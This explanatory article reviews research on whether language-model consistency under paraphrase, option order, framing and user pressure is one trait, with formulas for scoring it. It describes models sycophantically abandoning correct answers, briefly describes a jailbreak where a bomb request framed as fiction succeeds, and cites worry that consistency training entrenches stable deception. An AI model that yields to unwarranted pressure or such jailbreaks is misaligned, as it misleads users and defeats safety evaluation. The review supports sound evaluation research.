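# Consistency of language models across paraphrase, order, framing and pressure: one trait or several

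## Four ways an answer can change, and what a single trait would mean

A language model sometimes changes its answer when someone rewords the question, lists its options in another order, describes the same facts in gloomier terms, or tells the model that it is wrong. Researchers define *consistency* as giving the same answer, or a suitably related one, to versions of a question that differ only in ways that should not matter. Some researchers treat the four kinds of change as symptoms of a single weakness, while others find separate failures with separate causes.

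### One question in five versions

| Version | Text of the prompt |
|---|---|
| Plain | Of every 100 patients who have operation X, 90 are alive five years later. Of every 100 who have operation Y, 85 are. Which operation has the better five-year record: (A) X or (B) Y? |
| Paraphrased | Five years after operation X, 90 in 100 patients are still living; after operation Y, 85 in 100 are. Over five years, which one has the better results: (A) X or (B) Y? |
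| Reordered | The plain version, ending: (A) Y or (B) X? |
| Reframed | Of every 100 patients who have operation X, 10 are dead five years later. Of every 100 who have operation Y, 15 are. Which operation has the better five-year record: (A) X or (B) Y? |
| Followed by an objection | The plain version. After the model answers X, the user replies that this looks wrong and that the answer must be Y. |

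The right answer to all five versions is X. Each version after the first includes a *perturbation*, a deliberate change to the prompt made to see whether the answer changes.

A *paraphrase* rewords the question and keeps its meaning. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) used pairs such as "Seinfeld premiered on" and "Seinfeld originally aired on", each with a blank to fill. A model that completes one with NBC and the other with ABC has contradicted itself. An *adversarial paraphrase* is one the tester picks because it makes the model fail, so it tests the model's worst case rather than its average. If a model had an independent 5% chance of error on each rewording, a tester who tried twenty would find at least one error on 64% of questions.

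An *order effect* is a change of answer caused by the order in which options, examples or questions appear. If swapping two options moves the correct one from A to B, a model that prints "(A)" both times has changed its answer. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, which of two texts was better, then asked again with the texts in the opposite order. The model changed its verdict 51% of the time.

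A *framing effect* is a change in an answer when the same facts are described with a different emphasis. For example, "10 deaths in 100" and "90 survivors in 100" state the same fact, since a reader can compute either from the other.

*Pressure* is a user's stated belief, objection, appeal to authority or emotional appeal that pushes the model toward an answer. It can come after the model's answer, as in the table, or before it. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) put remarks such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?" before a sum to which A was the wrong answer. The model may respond to pressure with *sycophancy*, which is flattery or unwarranted agreement with the user.

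Framing and pressure overlap when a question's wording takes the user's view for granted. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) treats a model's answer as sycophantic if the model would have answered differently, given the same content, had the user taken another stance. Its prompts hold the facts fixed and vary only how the user presents a belief. The paper calls this framing, but it counts as pressure in the division above because the altered words convey what the user thinks.

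Pressure can be worded in different ways, so a pressure test might actually be measuring sensitivity to paraphrase. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, checked this by running three further paraphrases of each type of pressure on a subset of its benchmark. The spread between types was 2.1 times the spread between paraphrases of one type, measured in log-odds (a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%). The type of pressure therefore mattered more than the phrasing, but phrasing still had enough effect to blur the ranking of the weaker types. Because the check reworded the pressure and not the question, it cannot show whether models that answer reworded questions inconsistently also give way to users.

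This matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, because people use scores from an evaluation's particular wordings to predict how a model will behave under others. Irpan and colleagues describe a model that ignores a direct plea for help building a bomb but complies when the user asks for realistic fiction about building one. An evaluator who tried only the direct request would have passed it. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) discussed the same difficulty in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, warning that when a transient influence changes scores over a wide range, the result is a limited guide to a person's typical behaviour. One of their examples was telling test-takers to be truthful in one sitting and to impress an employer in another. If consistency is one trait, a quick paraphrase test would help predict how a model will treat an insistent user,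 and one repair might serve for both. If it is several, a model could pass the paraphrase test and still abandon a correct answer at the first objection.

### How two lines of research came to share a word

Research on paraphrase adopted the term "consistency" early. Elazar and colleagues defined it as invariance under changes that preserve meaning, and built 328 sentence patterns covering 38 relations, such as where a person was born. BERT-large, a Google model of the time, gave matching answers on 61.1% of pattern pairs. The study measured correctness separately, and also scored a baseline that always names the most common answer for each relation. This baseline was perfectly consistent but right 23.1% of the time.

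Research on sycophancy began with a different observation, that models trained on human approval drift toward what the user already believes. Perez and colleagues documented the tendency in 2022, and Sharma and colleagues found a year later that assistants often change their answers when a user merely asks "Are you sure?"

Chua and colleagues brought the two together by assembling nine biases in one suite and describing them all as a problem of consistency. The biases included a user's suggested answer, the "Are you sure?" challenge, the order of options, an irrelevant fact and misleading worked examples. If the aim is consistency, the model's own response to a prompt without the bias can serve as the training target for the biased version, so nobody needs to know the right answer. Irpan and colleagues extended the approach to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into granting requests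 it would normally refuse. They traced the approach to computer vision, where researchers had long trained networks to treat an image and a rotated copy of it alike, and argued that some alignment problems are better seen as consistency issues than as a search for the optimal response.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) present the broadest version of the single-trait view in *Position*. They bring sycophancy, sensitivity to paraphrase, social bias and gaps in logical generalisation under one objective, which scores groups of answers together because each answer may look coherent when judged alone. Researchers usually patch these failures one at a time, but Pres and colleagues suggest that the failures "share a common underlying cause".

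So the shared vocabulary comes largely from a shared training method, and the fact that one method suits several faults does not show that they have one cause. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, reviewed work from 2019 to 2025 and found no agreed definition of consistency, some definitions that contradict each other, no public benchmark covering every aspect, and very few studies of subtle, deliberately harmful rewording. They settle on "behavioural consistency", a term from personality psychology that means holding to the same principles across many situations and sometimes many years. Personality psychology also has methods for deciding whether a supposed trait exists.

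### What a single trait would have to show

Three things should hold if one trait lies behind all four kinds of change:

- Models that are weak on one test tend to be weak on the others.
- General capability does not explain that pattern.
- Changing the trait moves all the tests together.

A single trait could mean that models that are inconsistent on one test tend to be inconsistent on the others. Suppose a researcher gives forty models a paraphrase test and a pressure test. For each test, she records every model's *change rate*, the share of questions on which its answer differs between two versions of the prompt. The *correlation* between the two sets of change rates is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely they rise and fall together. Near 1, the models that change most under paraphrase also change most under pressure. At 0, ranking the models on one test doesn't help rank them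 on the other. Below 0, models that change more on one test tend to change less on the other. For comparison, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) cites a correlation of 0.815 between the mathematics scores of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests designed to measure similar things.

A correlation doesn't measure how high the rates are. All forty models could change about half their answers on both tests, and the correlation could still be zero. Chua and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 abandoned 50% of its correct answers after "Are you sure?", very close to its 51% for swapped texts, but one model is not enough to calculate a correlation.

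A trait that would explain such a correlation is a *construct*. Cronbach and Meehl define it as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". For example, nobody observes anxiety-proneness directly, so psychologists infer it from several measurements. Kearns (2026) applies the idea to language models in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. If two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath, both measure mathematical skill, a model that scores above average on one should score above average on the other. Such agreement between tests of one construct is called *convergent validity*.

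The agreement has to hold when the method of measurement changes. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, pointed out that every test score mixes the trait with the procedure used to measure it. If all four consistency tests used multiple-choice questions, models that handle lettered options badly could look inconsistent on all four, and the correlations would partly reflect the format.

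**Not just capability.** *Discriminant validity* is evidence that a test does not merely measure some other construct. For example, MATH scores should track FrontierMath scores more closely than they track scores on geography trivia. Kearns argues that if every benchmark correlates equally with every other, there are no grounds for speaking of mathematical ability in particular. Campbell and Fiske's classic example of a test that fails this requirement is a 1930s test of social intelligence. Three of its subtests correlated with one another at 0.30, 0.23 and 0.31, and with subtests of ordinary mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48. These correlations gave no sign that the test measured anything other than general intelligence.

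Language models make this trap easy to fall into. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, compared 96 configurations of frontier models (a configuration is one model at one reasoning setting) on twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with a mean of 0.79. The simplest model of a shared trait shows how that can mislead. Write a model's score on test $i$ as

$$x_i = \lambda_i f + e_i,$$

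where $f$ is the model's level of the trait, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the test reflects it, and $e_i$ is error peculiar to that test. With scores and trait on a standard scale and the errors unrelated, two tests correlate at $\lambda_1\lambda_2$. Two loadings of 0.7 give 0.49. Nothing in the arithmetic identifies $f$, though. If steadiness under paraphrase and steadiness under pressure each correlate at 0.7 with general capability, they will correlate at 0.49 with each other without any trait of consistency.

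The usual remedy is to ask what correlation remains among models of equal capability $g$:

$$r_{12\cdot g} = \frac{r_{12} - r_{1g}\,r_{2g}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{1g}^2)(1-r_{2g}^2)}}.$$

An observed correlation of 0.49 then falls to zero, while one of 0.70 falls to about 0.41, a remainder that a consistency trait could explain. Capability can also hide a correlation. Ren and colleagues combined a dozen ability benchmarks into one capability score for each of 26 chat models from 2024. The score correlated at −0.668 with resistance to sycophancy, meaning that more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. If capability also made those models steadier under paraphrase, a raw correlation of zero between that steadiness and resistance to sycophancy would become positive after controlling for capability.

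Even a careful correction relies on an unusual sample. Companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, Kearns notes, and the population of models changes far faster than any human population. Many of the 96 configurations are also closely related, so they provide less independent evidence than 96 unrelated people would.

If consistency is a single trait, changing it should move the scores on all four kinds of test together. Correlations can't establish this, because they don't show what causes what. *The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Psychologists can seldom change a personality trait to check this, but researchers can retrain a language model and run every test again. Retraining is most useful when the available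 models hardly differ in the trait, because correlations between the scores will then be low even if the scores share a cause.

In an early experiment of this sort, Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to ignore one cue, a user's suggested answer. Answer changes after "Are you sure?" fell from 50% to 17%, against 39% for a control model trained on its own unbiased answers. The order effect barely moved, from 51% to 49%, with the control at 48%. They guess that a swapped order contains no extra text for the model to learn to ignore. If so, the training taught GPT-3.5 to disregard intrusive remarks, which is a narrower skill than consistency. A failed transfer like this is evidence against a single trait only to the extent that the training changed that trait. The study's nine biases also included neither a plain paraphrase of the question nor a switch from lives saved to lives lost.

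## Arguments for and against treating them as one property

Developers usually train a language model one answer at a time. In supervised training they raise the probability of a good answer to each prompt, and in reinforcement learning they score each answer and make the high-scoring ones more likely. Pres and colleagues argue that this approach misses a class of faults. If a model tells a supporter of a policy that the policy works and tells an opponent that it fails, only comparing the two replies shows that the model was following the user's opinion.

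### The case for one framework

Pres and colleagues make the comparison with a *consistency function* $\phi$. For two prompts $x_1, x_2$ and the model's answers $y_1, y_2$, it is

$$\phi = \mathbb{1}\left[R(x_1,x_2) \rightarrow S(y_1,y_2)\right] - 1.$$

$R$ is a relation between the prompts, and $S$ is the relation the answers should have if $R$ holds. The bracket equals 1 when "if $R$, then $S$" is true and 0 when it is false, so a consistent pair scores 0 and an inconsistent pair scores −1. In the question about operations X and Y, $R$ could mean that the prompts are paraphrases of each other, and $S$ that the answers name the same operation. A model that answers X to the plain version and Y to the paraphrase then scores −1. If $R$ does not hold, the pair scores 0 whatever the answers are.

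Many of these requirements are *invariances*. Write $f$ for the model and $g$ for a change to the prompt. The model is invariant under $g$ if

$$f(g(x)) = f(x),$$

meaning that the change leaves the answer alone. Other requirements are *equivariances*, where the answer should change in a matching way:

$$f(g(x)) = g'(f(x)).$$

For example, if $g$ swaps two options, $g'$ must swap the letters, so that "A" becomes "B". Pres and colleagues illustrate equivariance with learning, where a model that accepts a new fact should start to reject every statement the fact contradicts.

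Changing $R$ and $S$ then turns one formula into a test for each kind of failure. Pres and colleagues define only the paraphrase and pressure versions, but the order and framing versions can be defined the same way.

| Perturbation | Relation between the prompts ($R$) | Relation required of the answers ($S$) |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Same question in different words | Same operation |
| Order | Same options in a different order | Same operation, so a different letter |
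| Framing | Same figures, given as survivors or as deaths | Same operation |
| Pressure | Same question, but the user reveals a different preference | Same operation |

Other researchers have defined the problem similarly. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) groups equivalent prompts and requires the same answer to every prompt in a group. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats sycophancy, jailbreaks and factual inconsistency as a single problem, in which a model behaves differently on similar prompts.

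The framework is practical because the training procedure can stay the same whatever $R$ and $S$ a developer chooses, for example by adding a weighted $\phi$ term to the ordinary training objective. Irpan and colleagues give a related reason why some alignment problems are better viewed as consistency issues. If developers write out an ideal answer to every manipulative prompt, those answers become outdated when the company revises its guidelines, and they are outdated from the start if an older, weaker model supplied them. Using the current model's response without the manipulation as the target keeps it up to date.

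Pres and colleagues attribute inconsistency to the assumption that developers can specify and evaluate behaviour on each input separately. They also predict that training on some consistency relations may teach models to respect others, just as training on a range of instructions taught models to follow instructions in general. That prediction is testable, and it would be real evidence for a common property if it came true. They do not want perfectly consistent models, and they accept that enforcing consistency could hurt performance on tasks where context should matter.

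### Why a shared form doesn't show a shared cause

However, $\phi$ can describe almost any fault. Pres and colleagues let it compare any number of prompts, and their definition doesn't rule out using only one. If $R$ picks out the prompt "What is 2 + 2?" and $S$ picks out the answer 4, an ordinary arithmetic mistake counts as an inconsistency. Their examples include sycophancy, calibration (whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy) and the generation of scientific hypotheses. This breadth makes the framework a convenient way to describe faults, but it also means that fitting two faults into it is no evidence that they are related.

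The same equation also applies to image rotation in computer vision, and there is little reason to think that a vision model's errors on rotated images have the same cause as a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users.

The cause that Pres and colleagues name is also a missing safeguard, which connects the failures less strongly than a common mechanism would. In a town without building inspections, houses may have leaking roofs and faulty wiring. The lack of inspections helps explain both problems, and introducing inspections might reduce both. But repairing a roof won't fix the wiring, and a leak in one house may be no help in predicting whether its wiring is faulty. Supporters of a single consistency trait want to predict one failure from another, so they would need evidence of a common mechanism.

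For sycophancy, Pres and colleagues themselves point to a more specific source, training on human approval. That can't fully explain inconsistency across paraphrases, because BERT-large had no such training and still often contradicted itself when the wording changed. A modern chatbot could still have some further weakness that affects both, but the equations can't show that it does, so the evidence would have to come from the model's behaviour or internals.

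### When a user's opinion is evidence

Paraphrasing a question or reordering its options adds no information about the answer, so the table's requirements are right for those two changes. A user's opinion can be evidence about the answer, because users are sometimes right.

Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.8 and option B a probability of 0.2. A user who is right 70% of the time on such questions says B. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives

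$$P(B \mid \text{user says } B) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.7}{0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.14}{0.38} \approx 0.37.$$

The model should become less sure of A, but A is still the better answer. Now suppose it started at 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The same opinion from the same user gives

$$P(B \mid \text{user says } B) = \frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.28}{0.46} \approx 0.61,$$

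and the model should switch to B. With two options the rule is simple: switch when the user's reliability is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer. A test that counts every change as a failure would penalise the model for getting the second case right.

The calculation assumes that the user is equally reliable whichever option is correct, and that the user's mistakes are independent of the model's. It also covers only a single opinion. Bayes' rule can justify giving weight to a user's opinion, but not giving it more weight when the user merely repeats it. If the user in the first case repeats the claim, the probability of B should stay at 0.37. A model that treated the repetition as a second, independent opinion would raise it to 0.58 and switch to B.

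Invariance is a special case of updating by Bayes' rule, because probabilities should stay the same when a change to the prompt adds no information. A paraphrase adds none, and neither does the opinion of a user who is right half the time on two-option questions. A defender of the unified framework could therefore rewrite the pressure test as an equivariance. If $g$ adds the opinion of a user with reliability $r$, then $g'$ multiplies the odds of the user's answer by $r/(1-r)$. But the right response then depends on the user's reliability, which can't be determined from the model's original answer. Training the model to copy that answer would teach it the wrong response when the user is reliable enough that the answer should change.

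The harm in ignoring a cue depends on how sure the model is of its answer. Irpan and colleagues treat "A math expert usually answers (B)" as an irrelevant cue when it is placed before the sum 2 + 2, where B is 5. If a model is 99.9% sure of 4 and the expert is right 95% of the time, the probability of 5 rises only to about 2%, so ignoring the expert does no harm. On a question that the model finds hard, ignoring an expert could be a serious mistake, and Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that trained models might learn to disregard too much.

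Some findings suggest that models treat claims in a prompt as evidence, though clumsily. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, added claims supporting a wrong option to multiple-choice questions that four frontier models could answer correctly. The models followed a claim more often when the prompt gave its source a better track record. When a user and a trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. Telling the models that the user would never see the answer made little difference. Shapira and colleagues conclude that factual sycophancy is a useful process gone wrong, in which models give a bare assertion more weight than it deserves.

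On this account, susceptibility to pressure is more closely related to the use of evidence than to paraphrase sensitivity. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%, so Opus would look much better on a sycophancy score. But when a credible source made the suggestion, including cases where the change would have been warranted, the figures were 27% and 98%, which means Opus was also harder to correct. Evidence can't be the full explanation, though, since models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

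### Measuring sycophancy against a Bayesian baseline

If some movement towards the user's view is reasonable, only movement beyond that should count as sycophancy. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment very close to the worked example. A model chose between two latitudes for a city, then was told that another model, with a stated accuracy of, say, 70%, had chosen one of them. The other model was fictitious, so the researchers could set its accuracy and its answer. They measured the first model's confidence from its output probabilities and calculated what an ideal Bayesian would believe after the advice.

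One study found that models change their answers too readily in some conditions and too rarely in others. They gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, relative to advice that agreed. They also kept an earlier answer too often when they could see it. Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was shown and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. A low change rate could therefore reflect good judgement, or a bias towards the earlier answer that offsets oversensitivity to criticism, and distinguishing the two requires a baseline.

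A model usually isn't told how accurate a real user is. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by comparing a model's estimates of how likely some outcome is, such as a negotiation ending in agreement, under three conditions. In the first, the model is given a relevant detail. In the second, it is also told that a named third party believes the outcome will occur. In the third, "I believe" replaces the third party. The third party's opinion controls for whatever information an opinion carries, and sycophancy is measured as any extra change in the estimate when the opinion is the user's own.

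Comparing the effect of a user's opinion with that of a third party's distinguishes models that a simple before-and-after test would treat as similar. Atwell and colleagues measure movement in log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. In one of their setups, Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, moved by 0.55 in total and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini by 0.40. From a starting point of 50%, the user's opinion would take Llama to 63% and the third party's would take it to about 48%. For GPT-4o mini, the user's opinion would give 60% and the third party's 58%. Almost all of Llama's movement therefore depended on the opinion being the user's, while GPT-4o mini moved almost as much in response to a third party's.

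Atwell and colleagues also check whether the movement makes a model less rational. They ask the model for its prior belief in the outcome, and for the probability of the detail if the outcome does or doesn't occur. Bayes' rule combines these answers into the belief the model should hold given them, and the model's *Bayesian error* is the distance between that belief and the one it states. Adding the user's opinion generally increased the error when the model had overreacted to the detail. When the model had underreacted, the opinion usually reduced the error, pushing the model towards the right belief for a bad reason.

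This second measure differs from the worked example because its ideal belief takes account of the detail but gives the user's opinion no weight. Giving sensible weight to a well-informed user's opinion would therefore count as error. The third-party comparison handles this better, but imperfectly, since a user may know more about her own negotiation than a stranger does.

Some researchers keep zero as the baseline. *Pander Score* (2026) measures how steeply a model's expressed confidence in a claim rises with the user's, again in log-odds, and a score of zero means that the user's stance has no effect. The score describes a model's behaviour accurately, but calling every positive score a fault requires a further argument. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) builds that argument into its definition of sycophancy, which requires a cue from the user, a shift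 towards it, and a resulting loss of *epistemic integrity*, which includes factual grounding, honest uncertainty and willingness to correct the user. A failure of invariance establishes only the cue and the shift. A model that changes its mind because the user offered good evidence does not meet the third condition, so it is not sycophantic under this definition.

### When a frame implies a fact

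Framing is harder to classify. *FramingQA* (2026) counts every framing effect as a bias, even though readers infer more than a sentence literally states, so responding differently to two framings can be reasonable. Suppose a surgeon says that 90 of every 100 patients survive an operation. A listener who takes this as "at least 90" concludes that between 90 and 100 survive. If the surgeon says instead that 10 die, a listener who takes this as "at least 10" concludes that between 0 and 90 survive. It would then be sensible to accept the operation in the first case and refuse it in the second. A surgeon who emphasizes the deaths may also be implying a warning.

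If frames work mainly by suggesting missing facts, supplying more facts should weaken them. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by letting models open a few information cards before choosing between a safe option and a gamble. Models chose the safe option more often when its description mentioned lives saved rather than lives lost. With cards available, this gap was smaller in most models, but it fell within the study's 10-point threshold in only 2 of 18 combinations of model and card limit. Ten combinations still showed an effect and six were inconclusive, so missing information probably isn't the whole explanation. The test is imperfect, though. Most of the added details counted against the gamble, and the models mostly opened cards about worst cases and reliability, which may not have settled what the wording implied.

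Some economists also model preferences as depending on the language that describes an outcome, and *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) surveys these models. On that view, two people who know the same facts can reasonably choose differently because they heard different words. This could justify a change of preference, but it wouldn't justify a model naming operation X when asked about survivors and operation Y when asked the same question about deaths.

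### Consistency, correctness and values

Even where a model should be invariant, invariance doesn't make its answers true or the model good. A model that always gives the same answer, for example, is invariant to nearly everything. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) points out that a model can be consistently sycophantic or deceptive. Africa and Mani expect consistency training to suppress bad behaviour that varies between prompts but reinforce bad behaviour that is already stable. Irpan and colleagues saw the same risk, and trained only on prompts where the model's original behaviour was safe.

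The usual reply is that consistency is still necessary. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) assume that nothing can have a value without some consistency, but add that a model would also need to be consistent about the right values. If a model supports euthanasia in one wording and opposes it in the next, it is hard to say what its view is. This is a good reason to care about all four kinds of consistency, but it doesn't make them one property, because having a value could require several separate properties.

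The condition also can't require perfect consistency, or people would fail it. Moore and colleagues scored inconsistency from 0, for identical answers, to about 0.46, for a complete reversal. Across related questions on the same topic, their human participants averaged 0.29 and Llama 3 70B averaged 0.19. Llama's scores varied widely by topic, from about 0.4 on euthanasia to 0 on women's rights. An evaluator could reasonably credit it with a position on women's rights but not on euthanasia.

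## How inconsistency is scored, and how scoring can create it

The change rate is the simplest score for inconsistency. If $a_i$ and $a_i'$ are a model's answers to two versions of question $i$, then over $N$ questions

$$\text{change rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_i \neq a_i'].$$

Subtracting it from 1 gives the agreement rate, which Elazar and colleagues reported for BERT-large. A study with $k$ versions of each question can also report the share of questions that the model answers alike in every version:

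$$\text{all-alike share} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[a_i^{(1)} = a_i^{(2)} = \dots = a_i^{(k)}\right].$$

Adding versions of each question can only lower the share of questions that a model answers the same way in every version. Suppose a model gives its usual answer 90% of the time and one other answer 10% of the time, at random. It would answer 82% of questions the same way across two versions, but only 28% across twelve.

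If the right answers are known, researchers often report how much accuracy varies between prompts. With $A_j$ for accuracy under prompt $j$ and $\bar A$ for the average over $k$ prompts, the standard deviation is

$$\text{spread} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(A_j - \bar A)^2}.$$

Other scores compare probabilities instead of single answers. If $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions of answers under two versions of a question, and $M$ is the average of the two, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* is

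$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a P(a)\log_2\frac{P(a)}{M(a)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_a Q(a)\log_2\frac{Q(a)}{M(a)}.$$

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. Finally, when the altered prompt contains a cue pointing to some answer $c_i$, such as a user's suggestion, the *signed shift* measures movement towards it:

$$\text{signed shift} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[P(c_i \mid \text{cue}) - P(c_i \mid \text{no cue})\right].$$

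These scores can disagree about the same behaviour. Imagine a test on which A is always right and B is always wrong, and three models that take it:

- **Random:** picks A 60% of the time under both versions.
- **Pushed:** picks A 60% of the time, but only 30% of the time after a user suggests B.
- **Offsetting:** always gives the same answer to the same prompt, but rewording moves 10 answers in every 100 from A to B and another 10 from B to A.

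| Expected score | Random | Pushed | Offsetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change rate | 48% | 54% | 20% |
| All-alike share (two versions) | 52% | 46% | 80% |
| Spread of accuracy | 0 | 15 points | 0 |
| Average Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Signed shift towards B | 0 | +30 points | 0 |

The change rate and the all-alike share pick up any instability, so they barely separate the random model from the pushed one. The signed shift detects only a push in one direction. Divergence detects any real effect of the wording but not its direction, and the spread of accuracy misses effects that cancel out. If a pressure study reports only a change rate, readers could therefore mistake an erratic model for a sycophantic one.

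### Disagreement that comes from sampling

Chatbots usually draw their answers at random from a probability distribution. The random model's answers differ if it picks A and then B, with probability 0.6 × 0.4, or B and then A, with probability 0.4 × 0.6. That makes 48%, although the wording has no effect at all. In general, two independent answers to the same prompt differ with probability

$$1 - \sum_a p_a^2,$$

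where $p_a$ is the probability of answer $a$.

A study that draws one answer per prompt can't tell whether a difference came from the prompt or from chance, as Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*. They draw several answers to each version of the prompt, then measure how similar the original prompt's answers are to one another and to the altered prompt's answers. The size of the effect is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these two sets of similarities. To test whether chance could explain it, they pool all the answers, repeatedly split them into two random groups, and recalculate the divergence each time. If few random splits produce a divergence as large as the real one, the wording probably mattered.

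A simpler correction is to repeat the original prompt and see how often the model agrees with itself. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, did this for 25 *LLM judges*, language models that grade other models' output. Their score is

$$\Delta = \text{agreement across wordings} - \text{agreement on an exact repeat}.$$

The random model scores 0, as it should. But the pushed model scores only −6 points, because its baseline agreement was just 52%, which left little to lose. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that noise can look like stability in this way. When Llama 3 8B rated the coherence of summaries, its ratings matched 100% of the time on a repeat and 67% of the time across wordings, a loss of 33 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost only 5 points, from 67% to 62%, but was no more dependable when the wording changed. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results for judges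 whose agreement on a repeat is below 90%.

Sampling noise also inflates scores based on variance. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, record whether each answer is correct ($Y = 1$) or not ($Y = 0$) and split the variance in two:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_{\text{questions}}\left(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{question}]\right)}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{questions}}\left[\text{Var}(Y \mid \text{question})\right]}_{\text{prompt sensitivity}}.$$

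They found that prompts account for up to half of a model's variance. But they ran each prompt only once, so the prompt term includes random variation, and they call their figure an upper bound. With enough prompts, the formula would attribute essentially all of the random model's variance to the prompts, even though they have no effect on its output. How much this matters depends on the task. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) separated the two sources by sampling each prompt repeatedly. Prompts explained 36% of the variance in the quality of creative output, and repeated sampling explained 11%. For the quantity of output, prompts explained 4% and repeated sampling 34%.

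### An estimate that removes the noise

With several samples per wording, a researcher can estimate how far the average answer really moved. Suppose a model says yes in 7 of 10 samples under one wording and 5 of 10 under another. The obvious estimate of the squared gap is $(0.7 - 0.5)^2 = 0.04$. This is too high on average, because chance pushes the two sample averages apart even when the true averages are equal. With $\mu_X$ and $\mu_Y$ for the true averages and $n$ independent samples from each wording,

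$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\bar X - \bar Y)^2\right] = (\mu_X - \mu_Y)^2 + \frac{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Y)}{n}.$$

Subtracting an estimate of the last term gives an unbiased estimator:

$$(\bar X - \bar Y)^2 - \frac{s_X^2 + s_Y^2}{n}, \qquad s_X^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(X_i - \bar X)^2.$$

Here the sample variances are 0.233 and 0.278, so the estimate is

$$0.04 - \frac{0.233 + 0.278}{10} \approx -0.011.$$

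The estimate can be negative even though a true squared gap can't. A negative estimate here means that the apparent gap of 20 points is no bigger than noise alone would typically produce. With the same yes-rates from 100 samples each, the estimate would be about 0.035, equivalent to a real gap of about 19 points. Averages over many questions should include the negative estimates, because replacing them with zeros would bring the bias back.

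A model can still do well on this measure by giving everything nearly the same rating. Oesterheld therefore divides the result by the variance of the model's ratings across the whole dataset, so that the score compares how much ratings vary between rewordings with how much they vary between different items. A model could still improve this score by giving more extreme ratings. Oesterheld used the estimator to look for a link between consistency and philosophical competence and found a weak one. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that some of the models that answered paraphrased benchmark questions most consistently had low accuracy, which shows that high consistency can accompany poor performance in practice.

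More samples per question don't make up for having too few questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes *prediction noise*, which arises when a model answers the same question differently, from *data noise*, which comes from the particular questions in the test. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, if two models each solve about half, answer each problem once and are compared only on their totals, their scores must differ by 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant. Comparing them question by question and averaging over repeated answers cuts that to 2–4 points. The same reasoning applies to comparing one model's scores under two wordings.

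Researchers can also avoid most sampling noise with *greedy decoding*, in which the model always produces its most likely next word. But this hides how close the decision was. If a rewording lowers the probability of A from 51% to 49%, a greedy one-word answer switches from A to B, and the change rate counts this as a complete reversal.

### When the marking scheme creates the inconsistency

A model that gives the same answer every time in different words can be scored as inconsistent if the scoring method recognises only some wordings. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this explains much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier studies. They tested four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Ministral 8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks, all with greedy decoding. Each benchmark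 had 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions around a question and, for multiple choice, the option labels and the requested answer format.

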